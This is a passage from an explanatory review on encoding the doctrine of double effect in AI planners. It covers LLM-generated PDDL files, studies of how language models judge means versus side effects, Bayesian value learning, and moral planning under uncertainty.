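Writing all this by hand takes a long time, and language models could do some of it. In *Principles2Plan*, a system from December 2025, a language model drafts ethical rules for a planner, but the user supplies the causal model. The user uploads a domain file, which defines what the actions do, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The language model generates a rationale for each rule, and the user rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The system then shows the new plan next to the one the planner would have produced without the rules.

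The system comes with example problems about self-driving cars, elderly care, and firefighting and rescue, but the paper reports no trial with users. Its performance figures come from an earlier test of the underlying method with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open model that is now old. The rules scored 0.82 on a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, and the model succeeded in generating code 82.2% of the time. The developers call these results "not exceptional". Similarity is also a poor test of causal rules, because "harm is allowed as a side effect" and "harm is allowed as a means" would probably score as very similar.

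The rules can't directly express a ban on using harm as a means, because the system converts them into action costs, which can depend only on what is true when the agent acts. For the robot that sets off an alarm in a house full of smoke, a rule could penalize the alarm whenever the resident can't see its light. But the cost can't depend on whether she would still leave if her ears didn't hurt, unless someone adds a simulation of that case to the state, and no step of the workflow does this.

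### Planning models written from a description

Other researchers have tested whether language models can write the planning files themselves. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave models a correct domain file and an English description, and asked them to write the problem file. A program checked whether the file was valid and whether a planner could solve it, and a language model checked it against the description. The model under test had up to three attempts. The researchers then compared the final file with a reference file, ignoring differences in names.

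The table shows results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, two strong models that newer ones have since overtaken.

| Problems | GPT-5.5 accepted | GPT-5.5 matched reference | Opus 4.7 accepted | Opus 4.7 matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots, logistics and satellites | 100% | 67% | 93% | 61% |
| The same, with a worked example | 100% | 98% | 100% | 67% |
| Problems with numbers or durations | 98% | 7% | 93% | 25% |
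| The same, with a worked example | 97% | 13% | 100% | 22% |

The low figures overstate the errors, because two different files can describe the same problem. For three simpler kinds of problem, the researchers could test whether the files were equivalent to the reference, and 93% to 100% of GPT-5.5's files and all of Opus 4.7's were. They had no such test for problems with numbers or durations, so nobody knows how many of the mismatched files for those problems were wrong.

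The language model that checked the files was also unreliable. Rosa and colleagues manually reviewed 24 files from the experiments and agreed with the model on only 13. The model had accepted three files that misrepresented the description and rejected eight that were faithful to it.

For double effect, the goal is the most important part of a problem file, because a harm counts as a means only if a listed goal depends on it. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo and Chrpa, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. That is probably accurate enough for testing games, but in a moral test the remaining errors could include a missing goal, and deleting one goal made the drone's forbidden bombing permissible.

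The causal information is in the domain file, which is harder to check. *PDDLCoder* (2026) uses language models to write both files and evaluates the resulting plans by running them. Its benchmark covers 23 domains, and the paper does not claim that the generated files mean the same as the originals.

Running plans can't show whether a model has the causes right in the way double effect requires. A language model could write that the resident of the smoky house leaves because of the light or because of the pain. Both descriptions would pass a test that runs the plan, because the alarm gets her out under either one.

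*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) corrects draft domain files using known plans and landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. This wouldn't help here either. The alarm always causes both the light and the pain, so both are landmarks whichever one makes her leave. An English description of why she leaves would be enough, as long as the language model copied the reason correctly.

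### Whether language models distinguish means from side effects

A language model could also directly label harms as means or side effects. Some evidence suggests that models respond to the difference. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) varied the causal structure of ten scenarios while controlling for whether the harm was avoidable and whether the agent acted or failed to act. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now very old, rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means. Human participants did the same when the harm was avoidable.

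Newer studies reveal less about this question. *CORDA* (2026) explicitly told models to sacrifice one person to save five, and they complied more readily in the switch case than in a transplant case. The transplant uses the victim as a means, but it also requires a much more direct attack on him, so either difference could explain the result. Each model also had cases, between 14.0% and 27.4% of the total, in which it could not be made to follow the stated priorities. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to apply a particular principle when labelling harms.

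A model can give the correct verdict without testing whether the harm is a means. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models all permitted pulling the lever in the switch case, as double effect does. But all five described their reasoning as utilitarian, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that pulling the lever "minimizes overall harm". A more informative test would use pairs like the two alarm tasks, which have identical outcomes, and ask the model what would happen without the harm.

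### Learning values from praise and blame

In an example by Lindner and colleagues, a robot doesn't know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad, and learns this from people's reactions. It assumes that people praise a good thing with a probability of 0.8 and condemn it with a probability of 0.2, and the reverse for a bad thing. After each reaction, it updates the probabilities of its four models with Bayes' rule. To find the probability that a principle permits an action, it adds up the probabilities of the models in which the principle does so.

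| | Both bad | Only cake good | Only deaths good | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After someone praises a cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After someone condemns a death | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Double effect permits baking whenever cake is good, so the praise alone raises the probability that baking is permissible to 0.8. Under the utilitarian principle, the probability stays at 0.5 after the praise, because baking a good cake is still wrong if killing three people would be even better. The second observation raises it to 0.8.

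The method is easy to mislead. Each person who praises a death multiplies the odds that killing is permissible under double effect by four, so after the observations in the table, two such people would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Lindner and colleagues don't say how high the probability must be before the robot may act. A single threshold for all actions would be a bad idea, because wrongly permitting a killing does far more damage than wrongly permitting a cake.

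They left uncertainty about causes for future work, but the same method could cover it. Suppose the robot with the alarm assigns a probability of 0.8 to the resident responding to the light and 0.2 to her responding to the pain. The probability that double effect permits the alarm is then 0.8. Setting off the alarm again would not change that figure, so the robot would have to ask her, or observe what she does when she is wearing ear protection.

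### Actions with uncertain results

The planning tests and Juno also assume that every action has a definite result. Kolker and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, if he waits for a delivery, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before it arrives, which leaves him a 16% chance of survival. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, 15% that only Hal dies, 15% that only Carla dies and 10% that both die. With a value of −10 for each death, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting −8.4.

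For each possible outcome, the planner checks whether someone looking back could fairly object to the choice. An objection from a moral theory succeeds only if another option turned out better by that theory and also looked better beforehand. If Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, an objection based on expected deaths fails because waiting looked worse, but one based on a theory that forbids all stealing can still succeed. The planner adds up the successful objections, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and picks the option with the lowest total.

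In a larger version with ten-minute steps, Kolker and colleagues treated Hal's life and Carla's life as separate concerns. When the two ranked equally, the planner chose to steal, with a score of 0.109. Adding a ban on stealing raised the score to 0.237 but didn't change the decision. When Carla's life ranked first, Hal had to wait. The decision therefore depends on the ranking, which people have to supply along with all the probabilities.

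The method is practical only for small problems, since the number of possible histories can grow exponentially. The theories in these experiments also have no condition about means, so Carla's death counts the same whether it is a side effect of losing her insulin or a means to Hal's goal.

### When a harm only raises the chance of success

The definitions of "means" for HERA and for plans both require the goal to be true in the end, which causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the resident responds only to pain and leaves in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, the robot hurts her ears but she stays. Her pain achieved nothing, so it doesn't count as a means, and the robot passes that condition because its plan failed. A sensible test has to use the probabilities from before the robot acted. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left "means" undefined when they sketched double effect for decisions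 under uncertainty, so there is no standard version to adopt.

A natural replacement is to compare two probabilities: the chance that the plan reaches its goal, and the chance that it would do so with the harm deleted and everything else kept. Suppose the alarm always gives the resident a 90% chance of leaving. Her pain has a value of −1 and her leaving has a value of 5, so the expected total is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. What varies is how likely she would be to leave if she saw the light but felt no pain. The table compares three possible rules:

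| Chance of leaving without the pain | Any drop makes the pain a means | Only a drop to zero does | Count only the benefit available without the pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | permitted | permitted | permitted (3.5) |
| 60% | forbidden | permitted | permitted (2) |
| 5% | forbidden | permitted | forbidden (−0.75) |
| 0% | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden (−1) |

The first rule is too strict, because it forbids the alarm even if the pain raises her chance of leaving from 89.9% to 90%. It is also hard to apply. A program that estimates the chances from independent simulations would need about 7,500 runs of each version to detect a one-percentage-point drop with reasonable confidence, and no number of runs could prove the drop is exactly zero. The second rule is far too lenient, because a push from the footbridge would pass it if the tram had a 1% chance of stopping by itself.

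The third rule extends the earlier proposal to ignore any benefit that depends on a harm. It seems the best of the three, because small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in the score. But it is less strict than the traditional doctrine. If getting the resident out were worth 50 instead of 5, the third row would total −1 + 0.05 × 50 = 1.5 and the rule would permit the alarm, even though nearly all of the alarm's chance of success comes from hurting her.

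None of the rules distinguishes between kinds of uncertainty. The 60% in the second row could describe a resident who responds partly to the light and partly to the pain, or a robot that is two-thirds sure she responds only to the light and one-third sure she responds only to the pain, since two-thirds of 90% is 60%. In the second case, the robot could ask her beforehand whether the light or the pain would make her leave.
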